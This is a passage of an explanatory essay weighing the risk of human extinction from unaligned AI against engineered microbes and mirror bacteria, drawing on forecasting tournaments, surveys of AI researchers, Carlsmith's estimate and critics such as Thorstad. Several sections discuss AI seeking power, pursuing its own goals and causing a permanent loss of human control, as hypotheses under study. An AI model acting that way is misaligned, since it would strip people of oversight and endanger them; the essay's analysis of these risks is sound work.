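A study by the Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern among 22 people, some very worried about AI and some sceptical, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results in *#200*, a podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Yet the worried group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important fields by then.

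The two groups' forecasts were much closer over the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of bad outcomes that included both extinction by AI and cases in which AI at least halved the population and greatly reduced human wellbeing. Karger concluded that much of the disagreement is about when the danger will arrive. This gives some support to ranking AI first, since even the sceptics saw a substantial long-term risk. But their 30% includes disasters that would leave billions of people alive, and the groups gave no matching forecasts for microbes.

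### When plausible steps mislead

A story made of plausible steps can sound more likely than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often rate a detailed description as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, although the detailed one can't be more probable. Six steps that are each 80% likely have only a 26% chance of all happening, but someone who finds each step plausible may still believe the conclusion. The objection is that the argument for ranking unaligned AI first persuades people because it is a good story.

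Carlsmith's method responds to the objection. It gives each step a probability and multiplies them, so every added detail lowers the result. He thought four of his six steps were more likely than not and still ended at 5%. The method can also push the answer too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People who split an event into many stages tend to forget that each probability should assume the earlier stages have happened, and they leave out other ways of reaching the same end. For instance, Carlsmith's sequence leaves out wars that people fight with AI, so a full estimate of the danger from AI would have to be higher than his.

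The reply's arithmetic is sound, but the reply gives much less support for the numbers it uses, which come from the same kind of judgement that the objection challenges. Several of them also assume that advanced AI will pursue long-term goals of its own across many situations. If that assumption is wrong, the chances of harmful power-seeking and of a permanent loss of human control would both fall sharply, and the product would fall much further than the ten-point changes in the table suggest.

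Recent forecasts show how much the case depends on its later steps, from serious damage to extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. Superforecasters were far less worried than experts about extinction by AI in 2022, yet here they were slightly more pessimistic about lesser harm. Agreement that AI will do serious damage is common, but it is weak evidence that the damage would spread to everyone.

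Carlsmith's estimate also can't establish whether AI ranks above engineered microbes. It gives the chance that humans permanently lose power to AI, which some people could survive. A fair ranking would need an estimate for engineered microbes with the same outcome and deadline.

### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad.

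The AI researchers disagreed widely. On the most general version of the question, their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, while the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. These figures come from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which compared the researchers' answers with those of 241 AI models.

Wording also affected the answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the median was 5% for three of the four questions about such outcomes and 10% for the fourth, which asked about human inability to control advanced AI. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction by AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different researchers answered the two versions, so they didn't necessarily contradict themselves, but the gap shows that a few words can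 move the median as much as several years of news.

AI Impacts ran the next survey in the series in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the main figures. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (about 10%), then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. On the general question, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%, twice the median of a year earlier.

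That doubling probably exaggerates the change. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents become slightly more worried. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If about two dozen of them had answered below 10% instead, the combined median would have been below 10% too. The share who gave at least 25%, about one respondent in four, better indicates how many researchers are seriously alarmed.

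Respondents also expected powerful AI sooner. They gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, rather than 2047, the earlier estimate. Ord had assumed an even chance by about 2120, so combining his one-in-five chance of losing control with the newer date would put the estimated risk from AI well above 1 in 10. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098, much closer to Ord's assumption. The researchers don't know why the two answers are 56 years apart.

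These surveys can't show whether experts rank AI first, because they cover only AI. A researcher who gives AI a 10% chance of ending humanity might give engineered microbes 1% or 20%, and AI Impacts would record the same answer either way. The general question also includes outcomes in which humanity loses power but survives, and it sets no deadline, so its 10% can't be compared directly with the 2022 tournament's medians for extinction by 2100.

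The closest thing to a comparison between unaligned AI and engineered microbes is a set of questions about worrying developments over the next thirty years, and the answers don't put unaligned AI first. Between 69% and 72% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups using AI to obtain powerful tools such as engineered viruses, while only 46% had that much concern about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Worry about disasters short of extinction could explain that order, but the answers are still a reason not to assume that AI researchers' high figures mean they rank unaligned AI above microbes. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended answer.

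### The 2023 statement and the warnings of 2026

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called for making the "risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. The prize-winning AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed.

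The statement did a great deal to make the subject respectable, but it lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war without ranking them. A person could sign it whether they thought AI was ten times as dangerous as engineered microbes or half as dangerous. It also gives no probability, and its signatories agreed only that the risk deserved serious attention, which a person could believe whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

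Individual researchers gave much more specific estimates in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning AI with human values, supported him. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate that AI has a greater than 10% chance of causing human extinction within the next decade. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also estimated at least 10%, a number he called absurdly high.

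Others gave higher estimates, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two of the highest. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and named no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments didn't regulate AI and companies didn't agree to slow down. His figure applies only to that scenario, which he may have hoped to prevent, so it can't be compared directly with Hubinger's.

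Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Christiano has been unusually careful to separate such outcomes from extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which gathers published estimates from Wikipedia and similar pages, lists his estimate as 46%. But in 2023 he gave that figure as the probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the probability that most people would die in that period at 20%.

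The interviews with Irving and Nanda come from a video series by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. The series' makers acknowledge that they found interviewees through their own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Opinion was more divided in a poll of a broader group, 50 Nordic researchers and experts, which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published in November 2026. It asked about AI causing extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance at between 60% and 80%. Other respondents thought the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

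Most of these people were talking about AI alone, but Coxon compared it with other human activities. "No other human activity poses this level of danger," he said, which ranks AI above engineered microbes as clearly as Ord's table does. His years at OpenAI and Anthropic taught him a lot about AI, but probably less about engineered microbes.

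## The case for ranking engineered microbes first or close to AI

People who rank engineered microbes at or near the top of the list think these microbes are a better-established danger than AI, and one that grows as more people learn to alter them. Microbes already copy themselves, governments have spent decades trying to turn them into weapons, and the laboratories that handle them have accidents. An engineered pandemic also would not require a new kind of mind. But most of these people are ranking causes of catastrophe or social collapse, and their case is weaker for extinction.

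### Who puts biology near the top

The astronomer Martin Rees brought the argument to a wide audience in his book *Our Final Century* (2003). He gave our present civilisation even odds of surviving to 2100. Writers often cite this as a 50% chance of human extinction, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) do in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, but civilisation could end with hundreds of millions of people still alive. Rees's figure also includes risks outside biology, since the book considers nanotechnology, superintelligent machines and reckless experiments.

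Rees made a more precise claim about biology in a public bet, predicting that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, took the bet in 2017, with $400 for charity at stake. Rees (2021) explains in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article he wrote with Pinker, that the terms excluded natural pandemics, so Covid-19 would count only if it had come from a laboratory. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals. The two men still agreed to wait for better evidence, but by June they thought it might never come. Ridley, a science writer, expected Rees to pay and thought that would be the wrong result.

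The bet itself has little bearing on extinction, because a million casualties is about one person in 8,000, but the two men's arguments are more relevant. Pinker argued that very few people want senseless mass killing, and that fewer still have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a dangerous microbe. He also thought any unprecedented extreme event was unlikely. Rees answered that rare, extreme events account for most of the danger, so even one success among many failures could be disastrous. Pinker's point about unprecedented events applies equally to extinction by AI, so it doesn't help rank the two risks. His point about skill is mainly a reason to worry less about microbes, and it holds only while the skill stays scarce.

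The Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 report gave synthetic biology a 0.01% chance of an infinite impact, but the foundation gave biology more prominence a year later. Symons reports in *Existential risk #1* that its 2016 assessment, a joint project with two other groups, listed natural pandemics, engineered pandemics and nuclear war among the most serious and likely threats of the next five years. The assessment mentioned massive disruption from AI as a possibility "in the longer run". This ranking covers a short period and fits the view of the 2022 superforecasters, who also expected the danger from AI to come later. Symons adds that the assessment put the chance of human extinction within a century at 9.5%. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives the same result, so the figure seems to come from an assumed annual rate rather than a sum of separate estimates for each cause.

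Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, bases his argument on the number of people who could do harm. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, he predicts that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people will be able to get the information needed to cause a new pandemic on their own. Suppose each had a one-in-100,000 chance of trying in any given year. If there were 30 such people, somebody would try about once in 3,300 years, but if there were 30,000, somebody would try every three or four years. This is a good answer to Pinker, who treats the number of capable people as small. But having the information does not guarantee success, and a successful attack would still fall far short of extinction.

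### A danger with a record

Governments have repeatedly pursued biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie drew on histories that describe seven state programmes before 1945 and nine between 1945 and 1994, with at least one active in most years of the last century. The same histories record 18 cases of use or possible use between 1915 and 2000, about one every five years. Most came before the international treaty banning such weapons, and many during wars between great powers, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie halved the rate to about 10% a year as their best guess.

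The Soviet Union signed the treaty but kept a large programme going until 1992, in which scientists tried to make agents more dangerous than those found in nature. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Accidents also happen in countries with good safety rules. Rees and Pinker mention a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, a livestock infection, that began with a leak from a British laboratory.

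Some groups have also wanted to wipe out humanity or most of it. The cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to kill everybody, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, and an American group called R.I.S.E. hoped to protect nature by destroying most of humanity. These groups already had a motive, while the argument for ranking AI first depends on one that a future system might or might not develop. Governments and most terrorists have a reason to hold back, because they can't predict where a contagious disease will spread. Rees worries most about a lone expert who thinks there are too many people and doesn't care who gets infected. He also doubts that any rules could stop every such person, since biotechnology doesn't need the large, conspicuous equipment that makes a nuclear weapons programme easy to detect.

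The harm these groups actually caused is far less alarming. A risk assessment that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite lists 42 incidents of biological terrorism between 1972 and 2014. Only one of them, the anthrax letters of 2001, was fatal, killing five people. State attacks did more harm. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of about 330 casualties each, and one led to an outbreak that killed around 30,000 people. Even that is less than a twenty-thousandth of the 800 million deaths in a modern catastrophe. The record is strong evidence that people will try to use microbes as weapons and that laboratories will leak, but it contains nothing close to a global disaster.

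Millett and Snyder-Beattie think the historical record understates the danger because altering microbes used to be harder. In a companion paper, which the Future of Life Institute summarises, they attribute the vast majority of the risk of a global biological catastrophe to human action rather than nature. The 2022 superforecasters, by contrast, thought natural pathogens slightly more likely than engineered ones to cause a catastrophe.

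### Why the deadliest diseases seldom reach everyone

A microbe that kills quickly has less time to spread. If each sick person infects one other person every two days and the illness lasts ten days, each case leads to five more, and a single case leads to 3,125 new ones in the fifth round alone. If the disease kills in two days, each case leads to only one more, and the outbreak doesn't grow. Strains that leave people well enough to move around therefore tend to replace strains that don't.

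Biologists treat this as a tendency with exceptions. A deadly disease can still spread widely if the harm comes late or if sick people remain infectious for long enough. Smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it, yet it caused some 500 million deaths in the century before its eradication. Untreated HIV usually kills only after eight to ten years, so an infected person has plenty of time to pass it on.

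According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, no existing disease combines the worst levels of lethality, contagiousness, global reach and resistance to treatment, but each occurs in at least one. Untreated rabies kills almost everyone who develops it. The 1918 flu reached nearly every community on Earth. Disease has also wiped out other species, mostly amphibians but also a rat species on Christmas Island. The most extreme human case the two researchers cite is that of the Western Abenaki, who lost 98% of their population when Europeans brought several new diseases to North America at once. If the world lost the same share of its population today, 160 million people would still be alive.

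Deliberate design might escape the trade-off between contagiousness and lethality, because natural selection favors spread, while someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible would select for harm as well. Rees and Pinker say that experiments in 2011, in which Dutch and American teams altered a bird flu virus, showed it was surprisingly easy to make the virus both more virulent and more contagious. This overstates the result, because the Dutch team reported that none of the ferrets that caught its altered virus through the air died. The Dutch experiment is better evidence that people can increase contagiousness than that they can combine it with high lethality.

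A released microbe would also keep evolving as it passed between people. If it killed too fast to spread well, milder variants could outcompete it. A designer would escape the trade-off between deadliness and spread only at first, unless the disease killed so late that milder variants had little advantage. This is why writers on the worst cases pay so much attention to slow diseases.

### Wildfire and stealth pandemics

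In *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), Gopal, Bradshaw, Esvelt and colleagues describe two ways a pandemic could bring down societies.

In their "wildfire" scenario, an obviously deadly disease spreads so easily that ordinary masks and lockdowns fail to protect the people who supply food, water, power and policing. Many of these workers die, and others refuse to risk infecting their families. Households run out of supplies and have to go outside, which spreads the disease further. Fear alone could start the breakdown, even if the true risk of infection at work were low.

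In the "stealth" scenario, most people catch an infection that seems mild or causes no symptoms, and the serious illness appears years later. By then it is too late to stop the spread, so survival depends on finding a treatment in time. Even if scientists noticed the microbe early, governments might hesitate to act because it would not yet have made anyone seriously ill or killed anyone.

Both scenarios end in the collapse of society rather than extinction. Gopal and colleagues set the fatality threshold for a wildfire disease at 20%, and they estimate that losing the workers who make and distribute fertiliser would starve three billion people. If a disease killed 30% of humanity and three billion more people starved, it would be by far the worst disaster in history, but about 2.6 billion people would still be alive.

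Gopal and colleagues put the yearly chance of a natural wildfire pandemic somewhere between negligible and 0.1%. If a state weapons programme were working with a suitable agent, they think the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic would mostly be between 1% and 9%. If the knowledge and materials to make one became widely available, the yearly chance of a deliberate release could range from the low single digits to the low double digits. Even a 3% yearly chance would come to 26% over a decade. But whether such an agent will exist matters more than the exact percentage, and the team is much vaguer about that, saying it expects somebody to discover or create one eventually.

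The team argues that even a Cold War nuclear attack on cities would have left most southern countries viable, whereas a severe enough pandemic would threaten every unprepared country. This argument ranks pandemics above nuclear war as a cause of collapse, though climate modellers who expect a long nuclear winter would disagree. The team doesn't compare pandemics with AI. It also thinks that fairly modest spending could prevent collapse, mainly by paying for better protective equipment for essential workers and for monitoring sewage for any genetic sequence that is rapidly becoming more common.

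### Three ways to estimate the risk of extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie made the most explicit attempt to quantify the risk of extinction from biological weapons. They used three methods because they knew that no single one was reliable.

Their starting point was the 2008 Oxford survey, which had the advantage of asking directly about extinction, but they considered its answers highly subjective.

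The next approach started from an earlier study, which estimated that laboratory research on potential pandemic microbes in the United States had between a 0.002% and a 0.1% chance each year of accidentally causing a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse. They then multiplied it by four, assuming that only a quarter of such research takes place in the United States, which gave a range of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Finally, they assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. This gave a yearly risk of 1.6 to 80 in 100 million.

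They called the one in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary" and meant it to be very cautious, but it largely determines the result. Assuming that one pandemic in 100 would be that bad makes the risk a hundred times higher, up to 0.8% over a century.

For their third approach, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the pattern of deaths in past attacks and wars. These deaths follow a power law, meaning that the frequency of attacks falls at a fairly steady rate as the death toll rises. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, the share of attacks that kill more than *x* people is roughly *x*^(−0.5), so a tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack about three times rarer. At that rate, about 1 in 70,000 attacks would kill more than five billion people. They assumed that there would be one attack a year and that a tenth of those that killed more than five billion would end in extinction, which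 gives a yearly extinction risk of about 1.4 in a million.

Wars become less frequent as the death toll rises, but the decline is slower, with an exponent of −0.41, so about one war in 10,000 would kill more than five billion people. A new war starts roughly every two years. The two researchers assumed that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the wars on that scale and that a tenth of those would lead to extinction, which gave an extinction risk of about 0.5 in a million a year.

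| Approach | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|
| 2008 survey, engineered pandemic | 2% |
| 2008 survey, natural pandemic | 0.05% |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Past terrorism, extended to larger attacks | 0.014% |
| Past wars, extended to larger wars | 0.005% |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie treat terrorism and war as the two ends of a range, but they are separate dangers, so the total for that approach should be nearer 0.019%. That is close to the 2022 superforecasters' 0.01% for engineered pathogens. The biology experts' 1% is much closer to the survey's figure, and Ord's 1 in 30 is above it.

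The low figures depend on assumptions that may not hold, so they aren't simply more scientific than the high ones. The power law is based almost entirely on death tolls from attacks with agents that don't spread from person to person, and the calculation extends it from thousands of deaths to billions. A contagious disease might not follow the same curve. Both calculated approaches also assume that the future will resemble the past, which Rees and Esvelt dispute. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept this and warn that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They mainly argue for spending money to reduce a small risk, and they conclude that the probability of extinction may be extremely low.

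None of the three approaches puts engineered microbes above AI when the AI figure comes from a comparable group. The 2008 respondents ranked AI higher. The power-law figure for engineered microbes, 0.019%, is one-twentieth of the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI. A fair comparison would need an equally cautious calculation for AI, but there are no past AI attacks to base one on.

### Why mirror bacteria could be worse than a pandemic

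Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. It could come only from a laboratory, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once.

In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Some of the scientists had previously hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had been sceptical that such bacteria could be a major risk. Their warning deserves some extra weight because some of them changed their minds against their own interests, although the group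 selected its own members.

Their argument begins with the immune system, which recognises invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. Reversed molecules might not fit the body's receptors, much as a left hand doesn't fit a right-hand glove. Experiments with individual mirror proteins support this. The body has trouble cutting these proteins into the fragments it uses to identify a threat, and the proteins don't reliably prompt it to make antibodies.

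Bacteria get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs all the time, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply until they killed the person. Unlike most disease-causing bacteria, they would not need to be specially adapted to humans, so the same strain might infect a very wide range of animals.

The other half of the argument is that mirror bacteria could build up in soil and water like an invasive species, and evolve as they spread. Viruses and tiny predators such as amoebae keep ordinary bacteria in check, but the viruses could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the predators might be unable to digest them.

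This would remove the usual limit on an epidemic, the shrinking supply of people to infect. A bacterium that lived in soil and water would not need human hosts, so it could kill them and still survive. Survivors on an island or in a bunker would face the same risk whenever they went outside, and infections in crops and livestock could leave them without food. Adamala and colleagues doubt that antibiotics or resistant crops could solve the problem, because nobody could deploy them across the whole living world.

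Of all the biological dangers, mirror bacteria come closest to matching the argument that an AI could reach the last survivors. The bacteria would already be in the environment, so they would not have to search for survivors. But the scientists called their analysis "necessarily uncertain," gave no probability, and did not predict human extinction. The Debrief quotes a report's warning that mirror bacteria could drive vulnerable plants and animals extinct, severely affecting the ecosystems that depend on them.

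### What critics and scientific bodies answered

The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, a briefing for the US Congress, notes that some researchers think it is too early to raise the alarm or call for a moratorium, since nobody has shown that mirror life is feasible or documented a threat from it. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher, an adviser to the organisation, raised a similar concern at a panel in Geneva. He worried that public narratives were running ahead of the science, and he favoured a few narrow prohibitions over sweeping global rules.

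The most detailed doubts come from a workshop in Washington in September 2025, which the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises. Participants said that significant evidence was missing and that experts disagreed about how dangerous mirror cells would be in nature. They did not know how quickly an immune system would respond or whether some natural predators could eat mirror cells. They also questioned whether the cells could compete for food, since much of what ordinary bacteria eat has a handedness too. Adamala and colleagues had already pointed out that many common bacteria can grow on nutrients with no handedness, which are available in many environments, including inside the body. This makes survival plausible, but it doesn't show that mirror bacteria would flourish against competitors that can eat far more kinds of food.

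The argument that mirror bacteria could cause a global disaster depends on several assumptions all being true. The bacteria could spread without killing many people if immune systems coped reasonably well, and an infection might stay as local as an ordinary laboratory accident if the bacteria couldn't compete in soil and water. Researchers can test parts of the argument with individual mirror molecules, but they can't test all of it without making the organism they are worried about.

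Scientific bodies have generally preferred precaution to waiting for proof. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the scientists behind the original warning described the statement in Think Global Health and estimated that somebody could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. *Mirror Life*, a 2025 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommended international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist and co-author of the warning, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that an accidental escape "could be devastating for the entire world".

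The National Academies did not endorse any of these positions. Their 2026 document records what individual speakers said at the workshop, and its list of main points is explicitly not a consensus. Many more people therefore agree that nobody should build mirror bacteria than agree on what the bacteria would do. Someone who put the chance of global disaster at only 1% could reasonably sign the Asilomar statement, particularly as the scientists who issued the warning see few benefits that safer methods couldn't provide.

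In July 2026, a RAND team reached the strongest conclusion so far about timing. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argued that prevention has to come before the first mirror organism exists, because containment might become impossible once an experiment succeeds. Their report adds little independent evidence that the danger is real, because it starts from the scientists' warning, which one member of the RAND team, Matthew Nicotra, had also signed.

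It is also unclear how likely anyone is to try. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists who issued the warning don't believe any researchers are now pursuing mirror bacteria. Kalra and colleagues say that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, and that people might build one because they reject the warning or believe they could control the organism. The work would need large investments and major technical advances. Companies are already spending heavily to build more capable AI, whereas the scientists best placed to build mirror bacteria have mostly agreed not to.

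Mirror bacteria strengthen the case for biology because they could threaten people everywhere, including those a normal pandemic would miss. But they are as hypothetical as the AI systems in Carlsmith's calculation, so anyone who relies on them can no longer argue that biology is the danger with a track record. The 2022 forecasters answered two years before the warning about mirror bacteria, and many may never have considered them, so a new survey could produce higher figures for engineered microbes.

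## The case that neither is likely to kill everyone

People who think both headline figures are far too high mostly accept that AI or engineered microbes could cause a terrible disaster, but doubt it would kill everyone. Their argument is strong for nuclear war and ordinary pandemics, where deaths would slow as the weapons ran out or the survivors scattered. It is weaker for an enemy that kept looking for survivors or a danger that stayed in the soil or air, though nobody has yet seen either on a global scale.

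### What killing everyone would take

In *Extinction of the human species*, the fullest recent review of the subject, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh lists the conditions a disaster would have to meet to cause extinction. It would have to kill virtually everyone, across the wide range of environments where people live. Any survivors would have to be unable to support themselves or have children. And people would have to fail to understand the threat or fail to respond to it in time.

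Suppose a disease infected 99.9% of the world's people and killed 99.9% of those it infected. About 16 million people would still be alive, half of them because they never caught it. Even if the disease infected everyone, it would have to leave fewer than one person in 1.6 million alive to bring the population below 5,000, the threshold for extinction in the 2022 tournament.

People who recovered from such a disease would be scattered, with about ten left in a town of 10,000. But most of those who never caught it would live in places it had missed, so whole communities would survive with their tools, boats and doctors. For this reason, sceptics emphasise islands and other isolated settlements, and a danger that could reach those places would be much worse than one that was only very deadly.

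Natural disasters give some evidence that people are hard to wipe out. Researchers once thought that the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago had nearly ended the species, but newer evidence makes that unlikely. Some scholars think people would survive even an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs. But an asteroid does its damage and stops, so these cases are a poor guide to whether people would survive an opponent that reacts to what they do.

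Countermeasures lower the odds further. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a model by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg that divides humanity's defences into prevention, response and resilience. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody releases a dangerous microbe this century, a 10% chance that it then spreads worldwide despite the response, and a 1% chance that a worldwide outbreak kills everyone. The chance of extinction would then be 1 in 10,000. The 1% is the hardest number to justify, because a microbe that had spread worldwide despite the response would probably be unusually dangerous. An enemy who planned ahead could also undermine all three defences by hiding its preparations, disrupting the response and then searching for survivors.

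### The reasons forecasters gave in 2022

The superforecasters gave no reasons for their 0.01% chance of extinction by engineered pathogens. The tournament's teams did explain their reasoning on smaller biological disasters, which Williams summarises. She doesn't separate the superforecasters' arguments from the experts', and she warns against reading her summary as a consensus.

For natural disease, the teams started with history, most often estimating that a pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years about once every 300 years. That rate would imply a 20–24% chance of another such event by 2100. Most forecasters gave lower estimates, with a median of 4% among superforecasters, and cited antibiotics, vaccines and better surveillance. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck people with no immunity to a disease that was already common elsewhere, as smallpox did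 in the Americas. The world is now so connected that deaths on that scale would require a new pathogen. But that connectedness would also help a new pathogen reach more places, and several teams listed fast travel and ageing populations as reasons for higher estimates.

For biological weapons, most forecasters counted only attacks that had killed enough people to meet the question's threshold, so on most questions they started from a rate of zero. Many also doubted that anyone would want such a weapon, because it is expensive and difficult to develop, nobody can aim it, and other weapons are available. One forecaster wrote, "I'm struggling to see the incentive for a state to resort to biological weapons".

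Others in the tournament answered that a country without nuclear weapons might want an equally frightening deterrent, and that an attacker might immunize its own people. They also mentioned groups that want everyone dead. This reply matters most for extinction, because such a group would see no drawback in a weapon that spreads to everybody. The teams' argument about incentives is therefore a much better reason to think biological war is unlikely than to think a deliberate attempt at extinction would fail. A past rate of zero is also weak evidence when the technology is changing, and most teams expected dangerous microbes to become easier to make.

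Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, recalled that many of the others suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. Progress since 2022 has weakened that argument considerably. But it can't have been their only reason for thinking extinction unlikely, because they put extinction by AI at only 1% even when they assumed AGI by 2070. They evidently also doubted that AI would attack people, or that it could kill everyone if it did.

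### Thorstad on Ord's biological and climate figures

The philosopher David Thorstad has written a long series of blog posts arguing that writers on existential risk exaggerate. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) disputes Ord's case for a 1-in-30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics. The post opens with Ord's remark that the number of people able to misuse biotechnology could grow thousands or millions of times larger as the technology spreads, which resembles Esvelt's argument.

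Ord's argument is a good reason to expect more attempts, but not to think any one attempt is more likely to kill everyone. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction, a hundred attempts in a century would add up to a risk of about 1%, and it would take about 340 to reach Ord's figure of 1 in 30. Anyone who accepts that figure has to expect either a great many attempts or a much higher chance of extinction from each one. Aum Shinrikyo is evidence that people with the motive exist, but it is still only a possibility that such a group could acquire the means.

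AI might supply the missing skill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the evidence behind warnings about this as limited, because no attack on the feared scale has happened. That is fair, but direct evidence would come too late to be useful.

Thorstad also says most experts agree with him that the existential risk from biology this century is quite low. He may be right, but the evidence he gave in an earlier post was thin. It consisted of a group of health researchers at King's College, an expert panel convened by one of them, and a paper by David Sarpong and colleagues. The 2022 tournament's 1% figure is no better a guide to what biologists think, because it came from seven unrepresentative experts.

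Thorstad thinks even Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change is too high. Ord concluded that the direct risk of extinction from climate change appears very low, so most of his figure has to come from indirect effects or from processes that scientists don't yet understand. The best reply to Thorstad is that hardly anyone has studied the worst cases. One model found that if carbon dioxide reached 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level, a common type of low cloud could break up and add another 8°C of warming, though the researchers stressed that large uncertainties remain. The lack of research on such dangers is a good reason to study them more, but it can't justify an estimate of 1 in 1,000 over one of 1 in 100,000.

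### Thorstad on the arguments about AI

On AI, Thorstad mainly disputes the singularity hypothesis, the idea that an AI able to improve itself would get better at making improvements, and so would quickly become far more intelligent than humans. In "Against the singularity hypothesis", he argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If half the time in AI research goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, an AI that did all the other work instantly would only make research go twice as fast.

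This is a strong objection to any account in which an AI becomes all-powerful within days. It is weaker against Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't depend on such a runaway. Many AI systems, each somewhat more capable than people, might together be able to take power. AI has improved very quickly since 2023, so the easy gains had not run out by then, but this doesn't show whether progress would continue to accelerate once AI did most of the research.

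According to the notes to *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, a podcast interview, Thorstad also argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that the highest risk estimates go to the dangers that are hardest to check, a pattern he calls "regression to the inscrutable". Ord's table fits this pattern. It puts asteroids, which astronomers can track, at the bottom and unaligned AI at the top.

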